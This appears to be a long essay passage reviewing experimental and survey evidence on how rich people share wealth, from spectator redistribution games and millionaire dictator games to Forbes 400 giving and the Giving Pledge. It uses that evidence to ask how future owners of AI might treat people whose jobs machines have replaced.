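The top 5% are also much less rich than the owners of AI companies. *Whose preferences matter for redistribution* (Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues, 2024) used the same survey to compare Americans earning over $750,000 a year with those earning $150,000 to $200,000. The two groups had very similar views on redistribution, although support kept falling slightly as income rose. This makes a sharp change in views somewhere above the top 5% less likely, but it can't rule one out among billionaires.

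### Business students and the cost of redistribution

Preuss and colleagues studied MBA students at Cornell, an elite American university, as people who may become rich. They ran the experiment with two year groups at the end of compulsory classes, so although taking part was voluntary, they did not have to rely on people who sign up for surveys. They analysed the choices of 271 students. A coin toss decided who got a $6 bonus in the luck version, and performance decided it in the merit version. The efficiency version also used a coin toss, but half of every dollar moved was lost.

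The students left an inequality of 0.43 after a coin toss and 0.61 when the winner had done better. Preuss and colleagues compared this with four surveys of the American public, which averaged 0.29 and 0.57. The comparison is weaker than these averages suggest, because the four surveys ranged from 0.16 to 0.46 after a coin toss, and the students did not differ reliably from the two highest. The better-off people in those surveys, most of them defined by a household income above $100,000, averaged 0.28 after a coin toss, almost the same as the public. A comfortable income by itself therefore seems to have little effect on how much inequality people leave, though the researchers' methods may have a large one.

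The MBA students' reaction to waste is stronger evidence. When half of every dollar they moved was lost, the inequality they left rose by 0.21. In a representative American sample facing the same loss, it rose by only 0.01. Undergraduates at Cornell's business school reacted almost as strongly as the MBA students, and so did members of the representative sample with incomes above $100,000.

Someone who cares about efficiency in this sense wants the total to be as large as possible, whoever gets it. The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket, because some of the money is lost along the way. These students were much less willing than the public to redistribute money when doing so reduced the total.

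Their ideas of fairness were also harder to classify. About 10% were egalitarians, 23% libertarians and 23% meritocrats, and the other 44% fitted none of these types. The unclassified students included a group that Preuss and colleagues call moderates, about a fifth of the whole sample. When a coin toss had decided the winner, a moderate might move $2 from the winner to the loser, narrowing the gap without closing it. If the winner had won by performing better, the same student would move $1 or nothing.

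When Preuss and colleagues asked the second year group what drives inequality in the United States, moderates often mentioned education, unequal opportunities and discrimination. Only 12% of them pointed to people's behaviour or culture, compared with 27% of libertarians. So most moderates did not seem to blame poor people for being poor, yet they still let the winner of a coin toss keep an advantage.

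Preuss and colleagues are careful about the cause, since business schools may attract people who already care about efficiency or may teach them to care about it. An experiment at Yale Law School suggests that teaching plays some part. In *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009) found that students whose instructors stressed traditional economic ideas put more weight on efficiency than those whose instructors drew on the humanities. Because the school assigns new students to instructors at random, the students' earlier views can't explain the difference. Selection could still matter, because the students had already chosen law school.

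### Selfishness or efficiency?

A person who refuses to give when half the money would be wasted may hate waste, or may be selfish and use the waste as an excuse. Spectator experiments avoid this problem by giving the spectator no stake in the outcome. The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015) describes a different solution, which Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits tried with 208 Yale law students. The students played a version of the dictator game in which the researchers varied the price of giving, so that a dollar given up might bring the other person ten dollars or only ten cents.

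Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014), in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, explain how to read such choices. They assume that each player chooses as if to make this quantity as large as possible:

*u* = [*α s*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) *o*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *s* is the amount the player keeps and *o* is the amount the other person gets. The weight *α* measures selfishness. At *α* = 1 the player cares only about herself, and at *α* = ½ she cares about both people equally. The number *ρ* measures how she trades off the total against the gap between the two amounts. When *ρ* is close to 1 she wants the largest total, and when it is far below zero she wants equal shares.

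Suppose that a player has $10. The table shows what she would do at two prices.

| Player | $1 given becomes 50 cents | $1 given becomes $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (*α* = 1) | keeps $10, other gets $0 | keeps $10, other gets $0 |
| Fair-minded, wants the largest total (*α* = ½, *ρ* = 1) | keeps $10, other gets $0 | keeps $0, other gets $20 |
| Fair-minded, in between (*α* = ½, *ρ* near 0) | keeps $5, other gets $2.50 | keeps $5, other gets $10 |
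| Fair-minded, wants equality (*α* = ½, *ρ* far below 0) | each gets $3.33 | each gets $6.67 |

The selfish player keeps everything whatever the price of giving, while the efficient one keeps everything when giving is expensive and gives it all away when giving is cheap. With enough choices at different prices, researchers can estimate both numbers for each player. In their study of the public, Fisman and colleagues had every participant make 50 of these choices.

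Almost 80% of the Yale students leaned towards efficiency, compared with just under 50% of a broad sample of Americans, according to *The Practice*. In an interview for Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill*, Fisman said that more than 30% of the students kept nearly everything in every decision, about twice the rate in the broad sample. Over 90% of the students who named a party were Democrats, so party was a poor predictor of how they divided money.

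Students whose choices favoured efficiency over equality were later more likely to take jobs in the private sector and less likely to work at non-profit organisations. If the same sorting happens elsewhere, the people who build and own large companies will tend to be those who mind inequality less.

The claim that elites are more selfish than other people is doubtful, however, because the students and the public played under different rules. *Are elites really less fair-minded?* (Nax and colleagues, 2021) points out that the public played ordinary dictator games, while the students played interactive variants. When Nax and colleagues repeated the study with ordinary rules for everyone, they found no significant differences between the classes, and any hint of a difference was in the opposite direction. This objection doesn't apply to the evidence on careers and instructors, which compares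 Yale students with one another. The idea that elites care more about efficiency also has separate support from Cornell, where the students and the public faced similar spectator tasks.

### People who cannot earn

In the merit version of the experiment, the losing worker had the same chance as the winner and did worse, whereas someone who has no income because machines do all the work never had the chance. *Trickle-Down Economics, Merit, and Redistribution* (Brunetti, Grimalda and Marino, 2025) tested something closer to the second situation. A real entrepreneur who earned more than $100,000 a year received $50 after completing a short task, while a real person who earned less than $10,000 a year received $1 and had no opportunity to do a task. Spectators knew this and could move any part of the $50 to the poorer person.

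Brunetti and colleagues recruited 1,146 spectators from the richest fifth of American households, with incomes above $150,000, and 1,200 from the poorest fifth. On average, the rich moved 48.8% of the money and the poor moved 49.1%. These shares were similar even though 48% of the rich, but only 27% of the poor, thought people are poor because of things under their own control.

Each spectator made 16 choices about people with different characteristics. The poorer person's usual working hours mattered most. Spectators moved about 3 percentage points less to someone who worked under six hours a day than to someone who worked over ten. They also took about 2 points less from entrepreneurs who worked long hours, and half a point less from founders than from heirs. Poor spectators took about 3 points less from entrepreneurs who gave a lot to charity, but rich spectators ignored such gifts.

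In an automated economy, almost everyone might work less than six hours a day. If spectators' attitudes carried over, people without jobs would lose very little because of this, and spectators might be more forgiving if they knew no jobs were available. The result is encouraging, but a household on $150,000 is far from very rich, and these spectators were again dividing money that wasn't theirs.

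An egalitarian AI owner would share with people who cannot earn, but egalitarians are rare among the rich. A meritocratic owner would have no reason to blame them, since losing a job to a machine is more like losing a coin toss than doing bad work. She might still think she had earned her fortune by building the company, and keep most of it. That argument would weaken once the company passed to her grandchildren. Even in the merit version, the top 5% moved nearly a quarter of the bonus to the worker who had done worse, so people can accept that someone has earned more and still help those who have less.

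Libertarians are the most worrying group. A quarter of the top 5% left an unlucky worker with none of the $6, and an owner who followed the same rule could keep everything the machines produced. But the unlucky worker lost only a bonus and still had $1 and any other income. Someone who won't divide a bonus that one stranger won over another by luck might still feed a person who would otherwise go hungry. The experiment didn't test that choice, so it can't show how many libertarians would. Moderates would probably leave the owners far ahead but give others something, which might be enough to live on if the economy had grown very rich.

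An owner who cares mainly about efficiency would consider how much is lost for each dollar that recipients gain. Automation would reduce that loss because sharing would no longer risk discouraging people from working. Taxes on AI profits could still slow investment, though, and an owner who expected her capital to double every year might see each dollar given away as a much larger loss later. Efficiency in these experiments is also measured in dollars, but a dollar does far more for a hungry person than for a billionaire. An owner who measured efficiency by the good done would think she gave up very little by giving.

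The fairness views of the rich may currently have less influence on redistribution than many people assume. Maréchal and colleagues compared surveys from 93 countries with how much each government redistributed. The wishes of the poorest and least educated 5% predicted redistribution best, and after accounting for those, the wishes of the top 5% added no predictive power. The pattern held in both dictatorships and democracies. They can't say what causes it, and studies of the United States alone have found that the affluent have more influence than other people. But if governments redistribute partly because they need the poor to work, vote or stay quiet, automation could leave the decision to the owners of AI, and it would matter much more which of them are meritocrats and which are libertarians.

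## What the rich do with their own money when nothing forces them

A spectator who divides two strangers' earnings gives up nothing. In *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015), the economists Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy tested what rich people do when they could keep the money themselves, through experiments with Dutch people who had at least €1 million in the bank.

### Dutch millionaires and a hundred euros

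Smeets and his co-authors used both the dictator game, in which the second player must accept whatever the first player gives, and the ultimatum game, in which the second player can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. Ordinary players usually give more in the ultimatum game because many people turn down offers they find insulting.

*High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* describes an experiment in which each millionaire had €100 of real money to divide with another player. The millionaire knew whether that player was another millionaire or someone who earned less than €12,500 a year.

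In the dictator game, the millionaires gave low-income players about 70% of the money on average. A meta-analysis of 616 versions of the game, cited in *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*, found that dictators give only 28% on average and that more than a third give nothing. The millionaires gave less when the other player was also rich, so they were responding to need.

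More surprisingly, the millionaires offered low-income players less in the ultimatum game, where those players could refuse, than when refusal was impossible. Fear of refusal can't explain the larger gifts. One plausible explanation is that the power to refuse made the game feel like a negotiation, in which a reasonable split is enough, while giving to a poor person who had no say felt like charity.

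This is encouraging for people who might one day have no bargaining power over the owners of AI, since it suggests that the owners could still be generous to them, and might even be moved to give by their powerlessness. But that depends on the owners seeing them as people in need. An owner who had spent years fighting unions, regulators and tax authorities might still see these people as opponents.

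The size of the gifts may also depend more on the situation than on anything particular to millionaires. In *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts*, researchers gave ordinary players different amounts of wealth before they played. Each side's wealth strongly affected offers in the ultimatum game, but when both sides had the same amount, offers did not differ reliably between rich pairs and poor pairs. Perhaps many people would give generously if they had a million euros and the other person had almost nothing.

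The rich may be less generous than the 70% suggests. For someone with €1 million, €100 is 0.01% of their wealth. The millionaires had agreed to take part in a study, and people who dislike giving may be less likely to agree. They also knew that researchers would see their choices, and they may have felt that a rich person ought to give a lot.

The €100 was also a windfall. *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games* found that dictators who had just doubled their money by luck gave away about 37% of it, while those whose money had stayed the same gave about 27%. Earlier experiments had found that players give less when they feel the money belongs to them, which is how company founders usually feel about their fortunes.

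### Letters to the wrong address

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, studied people who did not know they were in an experiment, which avoided the problems of relying on volunteers and of subjects knowing they were being watched. The experimenters wore the uniform of the Dutch mail company and put letters through the wrong doors in a medium-sized city to see who would send them on.

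The experimenters chose 180 rich households and 180 poor ones. The rich households' wealth averaged about €2.5 million, more than 90 times that of the poor ones. Every envelope was semi-transparent and held a postcard on which a grandfather told his grandson Joost that he was sending him some money. Half the envelopes contained a €5 or €20 note. The other half contained a bank transfer card for the same amount, which only Joost could use. Joost was a real research associate who lived in a middle-class neighbourhood. The experimenters recorded serial numbers to tell which households had returned the money.

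| Contents | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer card, useless to the finder | 86% | 48% |
| Cash | 77% | 28% |

A rich household has less use for a stray €20, which could explain part of the gap in the cash version but not the gap with the transfer cards, because nobody gained anything by keeping a card. Returning one took only about three minutes of effort, according to people in a separate survey.

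Andreoni and colleagues suspected that money worries made even this small chore harder. Wages and benefits in the Netherlands usually arrive towards the end of the month, so they compared return rates by the time since the last payday. The rate for poor households dropped by about eight percentage points with each week that passed, while the rate for rich households did not change. In an earlier version of the study, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017) concluded that the two groups cared about others equally after accounting for the pressures of poverty and the greater value of money to the poor, which would mean that the rich behave better simply because they have more money.

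The published version makes a weaker claim. Just after payday, and allowing for the distance to the nearest mailbox, rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely to return a transfer card. The economists could not say why, since the rich households also differed in education and social standing. They did rule out several explanations. Postal workers were not stealing the letters, because nearly all those posted normally from the same neighbourhoods arrived. Most poor tenants in a survey checked their mailboxes daily and knew how to return a letter. When a new postcard made Joost sound poor too, poor households returned 53% of the transfer cards, about the same as before.

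In another test, the experimenters promised households €20 for posting an enclosed envelope. Poor households posted 60% of the envelopes, more than they had returned to Joost. Rich households posted 69%, fewer than the 86% they had returned to Joost without a reward. Many of the rich seem more willing to take the trouble to get a grandfather's letter to his grandson than to earn €20.

This is good evidence that rich people can act decently without an audience or a reward. But sending on a letter shows honesty at least as much as generosity, because the money inside belongs to someone else. People replaced by machines would have no such claim to what the machines produce. The same respect for property that leads an owner to return other people's money could also make her feel free to keep all of her own.

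### The claim that the upper classes behave worse

Many people have heard the opposite about the rich, largely because of research led by the psychologist Paul Piff at the University of California, Berkeley. *Having less, giving more* (Piff, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) found in four studies that people of lower social class were more generous, charitable and trusting. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) followed with seven studies of misconduct.

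Two of the seven studies took place on the road. Observers hid near a junction and a pedestrian crossing in California, rated each passing car's status from 1 to 5, and recorded whether the driver cut in front of other cars at the junction or failed to stop for someone waiting at the crossing. Drivers of higher-status cars did both more often. The other five studies used questionnaires and laboratory tasks. In one, participants reported their total from five computerized dice rolls, knowing that a higher total improved their chance of a cash prize. The computer had fixed every total at 12. Participants overstated it by about a fifth of a point more for each rung higher they placed themselves on a ladder of social rank.

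Piff and colleagues' explanation is more relevant to AI owners than their findings about driving. They argued that people with plenty of resources depend less on others, which makes them more focused on themselves and more comfortable with greed. If so, AI owners who needed nobody might become more selfish than any rich person today. According to PsyPost's *Relying on the wealthy to give back to society is psychologically improbable* (2011), some of the researchers concluded from this line of work that differences in how the classes think should inform debates about public policy.

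The evidence was weaker than the publicity suggested. The crossing study included only 5 cars of the lowest status and 13 of the highest. The main results of all seven studies were statistically significant, but most only narrowly. Small studies of a real but modest effect should sometimes miss significance, so seven significant results, most of them narrow, suggest that some failures went unreported, as the psychologist Gregory Francis argued in the same journal later that year. A car is also a poor guide to wealth, as Andreoni and colleagues point out, and a rich driver can more easily afford a fine.

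Attempts to repeat the studies have mostly failed to confirm them. Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated both road studies with larger samples and a plan registered in advance, and found no sign that people of higher status behaved worse. According to Folia, a campus newspaper in Amsterdam, the researchers watched traffic in Maastricht, Aachen, Rotterdam and Berkeley and found no difference between cheap and expensive cars in any of the four cities. Smeets, who had also led the millionaire experiment, told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that the findings did not mean rich people were nice, only that they were "able and willing to do more".

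*A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* (Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues, 2017) repeated the last of Piff's seven studies four times. In the original, lower-class participants became as willing to cheat at work as upper-class ones after listing three benefits of greed. According to the replication database entry *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (FORRT), this pattern disappeared when the researchers combined the new results with the old.

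One later study does support Piff. In Las Vegas, University of Nevada researchers filmed a pedestrian trying to cross a wide road and then looked up the value of the cars. Most drivers did not stop, and those in more expensive cars were the least likely to, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study car price is a predictor of driver aggression towards walkers* (2020). Expensive cars may attract aggressive drivers in some places, but that would be little evidence of how rich people treat the poor when they aren't in a hurry.

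### Larger samples

Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, used large surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries. People of higher class were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer, and they gave a larger percentage of their income. In a game with 1,421 players, they were also more trusting and more trustworthy with a stranger. None of the analyses showed the negative effect that Piff's work predicted. *Does economic inequality moderate the effect of class on prosocial behavior?* notes that other European studies had similar results. For example, doctors gave more than nurses in a dictator game.

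*Social class and prosociality* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), the largest review so far, combined 471 studies with 2.3 million participants in 60 societies. The correlation between class and helpful or generous behaviour was 0.065, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If you picked two people at random and guessed that the one of higher class was more generous, you would be right about 52 times in 100, assuming both traits follow the usual bell curve.

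The correlation between social class and prosociality was twice as strong when people gave up something real (0.079) as when they only said what they intended to do (0.039). This fits the idea that the classes want to help about equally but differ in what they can afford. The correlation was also stronger when others could see what people did (0.065) than when they could not (0.016). *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025) suggests that the upper classes may care a little more about the reputation they gain from public generosity, but cautions that only a few studies looked at this.

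A large experiment casts doubt on that explanation. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025) retested 35 claims about class with 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. About half held up, but none of the three about behaviour did. One of these was that higher-class people give more when others are watching and lower-class people give more in private, and there was no sign of it in any country. Higher-class participants were also slightly less willing to deceive someone in a negotiation, the reverse of what Piff had found.

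Batruch and colleagues did find that people of higher class scored higher on narcissism and on entitlement, the feeling of deserving more than others, in three of the four countries. In the United States the correlations were about 0.25, much stronger than any found in the studies of generosity. However, people rated their own social rank, and narcissists may well rate theirs too highly. If the link is real, rich people can feel more deserving than others and still behave no worse towards them in small matters. Entitlement may matter more when people decide who should keep a fortune.

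The most recent analysis, *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke, 2026), tries to explain why the studies disagree. It takes the studies in Wu's review that measured real behaviour and people's actual income, education or occupation, and sorts them by whether helping cost money and whether the helper dealt directly with the person in need.

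| Correlation between class and helping | Helping costs money | Helping costs no money |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing directly with the person in need | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Helping at a distance | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The upper classes help more at a distance, particularly with money, but barely more in person. Ellwood (2022), in *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money*, similarly reports that people of higher status gave more money but less time. Stark and colleagues' explanation, which keeps part of Piff's theory, is that working-class people rely on one another and so feel more obliged to help someone in front of them, but often can't afford to send money to strangers.

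They looked for this mechanism in a German survey with about 8,500 participants. Higher-class people felt more in control of their lives, and people who felt more in control spent less time looking after someone who needed care. The effect was tiny, and the survey measured dependence on others with a single question. Batruch and colleagues found that higher-class people saw themselves as more independent of others only in India. Needing nobody may make people care less, but there is not much evidence that it does.

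The table is mildly reassuring for people who would depend on the generosity of AI owners, since a transfer to millions of strangers is help at a distance that costs the giver money. However, "higher class" in most of these studies means having a degree and a good salary. Hardly any participants were very rich, so a correlation of 0.12 across the ordinary range of incomes can't be extended to billionaires.

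Researchers also disagree about whether the rich are less generous where the gap between rich and poor is very wide. In 2015 the psychologist Stéphane Côté and his colleagues reported that Americans with high incomes were less generous than poorer people only in the more unequal states. *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* reached the opposite conclusion. Wu and colleagues found that the link between class and generosity did not vary reliably with any feature of society they examined.

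### Does money or power change people?

All these studies compare people who are already rich with people who aren't, so they can't show whether the same person would act differently after becoming much richer. Lotteries help because they hand out money at random among people who play the same amount.

Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green surveyed 342 American lottery winners for *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (2006). Those who had won more were more hostile to the estate tax, a tax on large inheritances, and slightly more hostile to government redistribution, but the size of the win made little difference to their broader views about inequality and the role of government. In Britain, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald followed people before and after small and medium-sized lottery wins for *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (2014). Winners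 became more likely to support the Conservatives and to think that ordinary people already got a fair share of the nation's wealth, and larger wins had larger effects.

Getting rich seems to turn people against taxes they would have to pay, while the evidence that it changes their wider values is mixed. The winners in these studies had done nothing to earn the money, and few won enough to join the very rich. Founders, who feel they earned their money, might shift further. Neither study measured whether winners became less willing to give.

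Piff and colleagues tried to produce the effect of status in the laboratory by having some participants compare themselves with people at the very bottom of society, which made them feel higher in rank, and others with people at the very top. The experimenter then offered everyone sweets from a jar, mentioning that the rest would go to children in a nearby laboratory. Those who felt higher in rank took 1.17 sweets on average, and the others took 0.60. The difference is large in relative terms but only about half a sweet, and feeling higher in rank for a few minutes is very different from owning a fortune.

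Power over other people is closer to what AI owners might have. Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder, François Pralong and John Antonakis studied the effects of such power in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They made some participants leaders, who decided how much money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could choose an option that benefited the group or one that raised their own pay but reduced the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers each leader had and how freely the leader could choose.

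In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more freedom took the corrupt option more often. A second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who had scored as more honest beforehand behaved better at first, but power still affected them as the game went on. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone, though with a sample of this size, that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

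Because the researchers decided who got more power, the leaders' earlier character can't explain the difference between the groups. But a leader with more followers can also have more to gain from the corrupt option, so some of the difference may be a response to temptation rather than to power itself. The leaders also had power over only a few strangers, for a short time and with small sums at stake. They faced no elections, courts or newspapers, though in the extreme case an AI owner might not either.

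The millionaire experiment, where people without power received more, probably turned out differently because its recipients were poor and the followers here were not. The leaders in Bendahan and his colleagues' experiment had no special reason to pity their followers, whereas a millionaire paired with someone on less than €12,500 a year could hardly miss the need. If this explanation is right, powerless people are safest when the powerful can see that they are poor and when helping them costs little.

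### From a hundred euros to a fortune

For someone with €1 million, €70 given away from a €100 windfall is 0.007% of their wealth. The same fraction would be €11 for a Dutch household with the average wealth of €157,000 at the time of the envelope experiment. For someone with €10 billion it would be €700,000, enough to pay 56 people €12,500 each for one year. The important question is whether the rich would give away 70% of everything they receive or only of small sums they would never miss, and no researchers have been able to afford an experiment that tests this.

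The small stakes would matter less if AI made supporting everyone else as cheap for its owners as €70 was for the Dutch millionaires. But each millionaire made one gift to one poor person, with the money already in hand and a researcher asking for a decision. An owner would have to set up payments to millions or billions of people and keep them going for decades. There might be nobody in a position to ask for this, and an owner who would agree if asked might never set up the payments unprompted.

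The Dutch households who returned Joost's letter thought nobody was watching, but they had grown up in a country where courts enforce contracts and neighbours notice bad behaviour. Habits learned under those constraints may have become part of their characters, and could last long after the constraints were gone. The first generation of AI owners would presumably have such habits too, but their grandchildren might not if they grew up never needing anyone outside the family.

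These experiments give good reason to reject the idea that rich people are unusually callous. When helping requires little of them and the need or the right thing to do is obvious, they behave at least as well as everyone else. There is less evidence on power, and it is less reassuring. Ordinary participants took more from others once they had the chance, including many who had seemed honest. Both sets of evidence are relevant to an AI owner with a fortune and no effective check on its use.

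## What billionaires give, and how the Giving Pledge has been kept

Although the Dutch millionaires gave away most of a €100 windfall, the richest Americans have given away about a twentieth of their fortunes. Every year *Forbes* lists the 400 richest people in the United States and estimates how much each has given to charity over a lifetime. In the 2025 edition, which Graphic Online reprinted, the 400 had given $319 billion. That was $32 billion more than a year earlier, but as a share of their wealth it fell from 5% to 4.6%. Three-quarters of them had given less than 5% of their fortunes, including 40% who had given less than 1%.

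The share fell because their wealth grew faster than their giving. According to *It Now Takes $4.4B To Make the Forbes 400* (2026), the list's combined wealth rose again the following year, from $6.6 trillion to $8 trillion. That increase was more than four times what everyone on the 2025 list combined had ever given.

When *Forbes* counts giving, it leaves out pledges and money sitting in donor-advised funds, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Lower Than Ever* (2021). These funds are charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. The choice of method can greatly change a person's record. Elon Musk has given 0.06% of his fortune on the *Forbes* count, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), from the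 think tank the Institute for Policy Studies, credits him with $8.4 billion, about 2% of his wealth at the time. Most of that was Tesla stock he gave to his own foundation.

Even the biggest donors' giving has not kept pace with their wealth. The 25 who have given most have donated $275 billion, or 14% of their combined wealth, the lowest share since 2021, according to The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers*. Seventeen of them have given more than 10%. Among the 12 richest Americans, only Warren Buffett had given more than 10%, according to IBTimes UK.

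### How a fortune outruns its gifts

Lifetime totals don't show how little the very rich give in a typical year. The economist Gabriel Zucman calculated that the ten richest Americans gave an average of 0.94% of their wealth in 2018, Business Insider reported. In 2025 the country's 50 largest donors gave a total of $22.4 billion, according to Independent Tribune's *Top 50 Donors*. Only 19 of them were on the Forbes 400, but even if all the money had come from people on that list, it would have been about 0.3% of the list's combined wealth.

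Suppose a woman has $10 billion, her investments return 10% a year, and she gives away 2% of her fortune every year, more than twice the rate Zucman found. She gives $200 million in the first year, and her fortune still grows by 8% a year. The table shows the size of her fortune after 15 years at this rate of giving and at higher rates.

| Given each year | Fortune after 15 years | Total given | Share given |
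|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $31.7 billion | $5.4 billion | 15% |
| 5% | $20.8 billion | $10.8 billion | 34% |
| 10% | $10 billion | $15 billion | 60% |

The last column divides her total gifts by the sum of her gifts and her remaining fortune. If she gives a fraction *g* of her fortune each year and earns a return *r*, this share rises towards *g*/*r* but never passes it. If she gives 2% and earns 10%, the share stays below 20% however long she lives. To give away half in her lifetime, she would have to give more than half of her returns every year. If she gave all of her returns, she would reach half in ten years and still have the $10 billion she started with.

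A reasonable argument for giving slowly is that it can increase the total given. If the 2% donor left everything to charity after 15 years, her gifts would total about $37 billion, compared with $25 billion for the 10% donor who did the same. Waiting makes sense if the money grows faster than the problem does. But the larger total depends on the donor making the final gift, which would come too late to help people who went hungry in the first year.

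### Where the money goes

Much of what billionaires give goes first to an institution that will give it away later. The Giving Pledge is a public promise to give away half one's wealth. Collins and colleagues estimate that the Americans who signed it in its first year had donated $206 billion by 2025. About 80% of that went to private foundations, which are charities that one donor or family usually funds and controls.

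American law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of its assets a year. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, found that the 144 foundations with more than $1 billion had a median payout of 5.1% in 2024. Foundations' investments earned about 12% that year, and about 7.2% a year over five years. Many large foundations, like the woman in the example, therefore grow while they give.

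Some of the payout also does not go directly to working charities. Salaries count towards the 5% minimum. America Online founder Steve Case's foundation paid its trustees and best-paid staff about $1.6 million over five years, more than it gave in grants. Grants to donor-advised funds count too, and over ten years 73% of the grants from hedge fund manager Paul Singer's foundation went into such funds. Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, and in 2025 four of the largest sponsors held an average of $6.84 for every $1 they paid out.

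Some foundations spend their money rather than hoard it. Foundations set up by the living original signers of the Pledge paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets in 2023, and Bill Gates has said that his foundation will spend all its money and close by 2045.

Much of the money that reaches working charities goes to universities, medical centres, museums and concert halls. Collins and colleagues found that at least 24 of the 57 original signers gave mostly to institutions they had founded, nearly all of them medical or educational. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy 50 2026* (2026), the three largest donors of 2025 were Michael Bloomberg, Gates and the estate of Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Gates. Bloomberg gave $4.3 billion to causes including climate change, public health and city government, Gates gave $3.7 billion to his foundation, and Allen's estate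 gave $3.1 billion to a fund for science and technology.

The Gates Foundation is the main exception to the pattern of giving close to home, because much of its work is on health and poverty in poor countries. MacKenzie Scott, the ex-wife of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, has made thousands of gifts to charities, many of which work on racial and gender equity. She lets the charities decide how to spend the money. But even these donors mostly pay for projects and organisations, so the displaced clerk in Manila might get a better vaccine from them but would still have no income.

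### What makes billionaires give

Tax deductions lower the price of giving. If a donor pays income tax at 37% and can deduct her gifts, giving $1 costs her 63 cents. Someone who gives shares that have risen in value can also avoid capital gains tax and, later, estate tax on them. Collins and colleagues put the total subsidy for the richest donors at up to 73 cents per dollar given.

Musk made his largest gift in 2021, when he gave $5.7 billion of shares to his foundation. He also sold more than $16 billion of Tesla shares that year, which exposed him to a tax bill of up to $10.7 billion. Collins and colleagues estimate that the gift saved him about $4.6 billion in tax, in which case it cost him about 20 cents for each dollar given.

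Economists' estimates of how much donors respond to the after-tax price of giving vary widely, but a common finding for American taxpayers is that a 1% rise in the price reduces giving by about 1%. On that assumption, a donor who lost a deduction worth 37% of the gift would give 37% less, and one who lost a subsidy worth 73% would give 73% less. The second figure is a guess, because such estimates come mostly from people much less rich than billionaires.

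A recent change in the law is little help in judging how much tax affects billionaires' giving. Since 2026, Americans who itemise their deductions can deduct only gifts above 0.5% of their income. Wyde, a newsletter, says this will cost charities a projected $5.7 billion. That is less than 1% of all American giving. A billionaire who gives well above the threshold still gets a deduction on the next dollar, so the change barely affects what it costs her to give more. Tax clearly affects timing, at least, since wealthy donors put record sums into donor-advised funds before the new rules took effect.

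Tax deductions encourage giving only among people who owe tax. If AI owners became powerful enough to stop paying tax, they would lose this incentive, because each dollar they gave would cost them a full dollar.

Some donors already pass up part of the tax advantage. Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, evidently value control more than an early tax deduction. They do most of their giving through a company, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. They get no deduction when they put Meta shares into it, but they keep control of the shares and can also use the money for investments and lobbying.

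Many donors value recognition, judging by the number of medical schools named after them. *Forbes* is trying to use this to encourage giving. Good Good Good's *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away* (2026) describes the new measure, which the magazine's editor, Randall Lane, presented alongside a poll in which only 31% of people viewed billionaires favourably. But some donors, such as Ken Langone, prefer to give anonymously. Langone says he and his wife announced a $300 million commitment to New York University's medical centre only because the university thought it would attract other donors.

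Religion can lead people to give and also to keep their giving private. David and Barbara Green, evangelical Christians who founded the craft chain Hobby Lobby, gave half its earnings to charity every year and eventually gave away ownership of the company. They have published little about where the money went. Collins and colleagues note that their data has gaps partly because some donors keep their giving secret for religious reasons.

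Scott has written that giving engages the same pleasure centres in the brain as food and sex (Fortune, 2026), so warm glow is probably one of her motives.

The rich give most reliably at death, when they can no longer keep their fortunes. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that charitable bequests came to $62 billion in 2025. The estate tax encourages these bequests because money left to charity is exempt.

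### A promise that nobody can enforce

Gates, his then wife Melinda French Gates and Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in August 2010. Signers promise to give most of their wealth to charitable causes, in their lifetimes or in their wills. The Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated July, counts more than 250 signers from 30 countries. To join, people must be worth at least $1 billion, or have given away so much that they no longer are.

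The Pledge is a public statement with no legal force. Signers don't transfer any money by signing, don't have to choose a charity, and can't be sued for changing their minds. The organisation does not collect donations, and its fact sheet says that signers "give at their own pace". The only penalty for breaking the promise is embarrassment if somebody finds out, and the organisation does not publish a record of who has given what.

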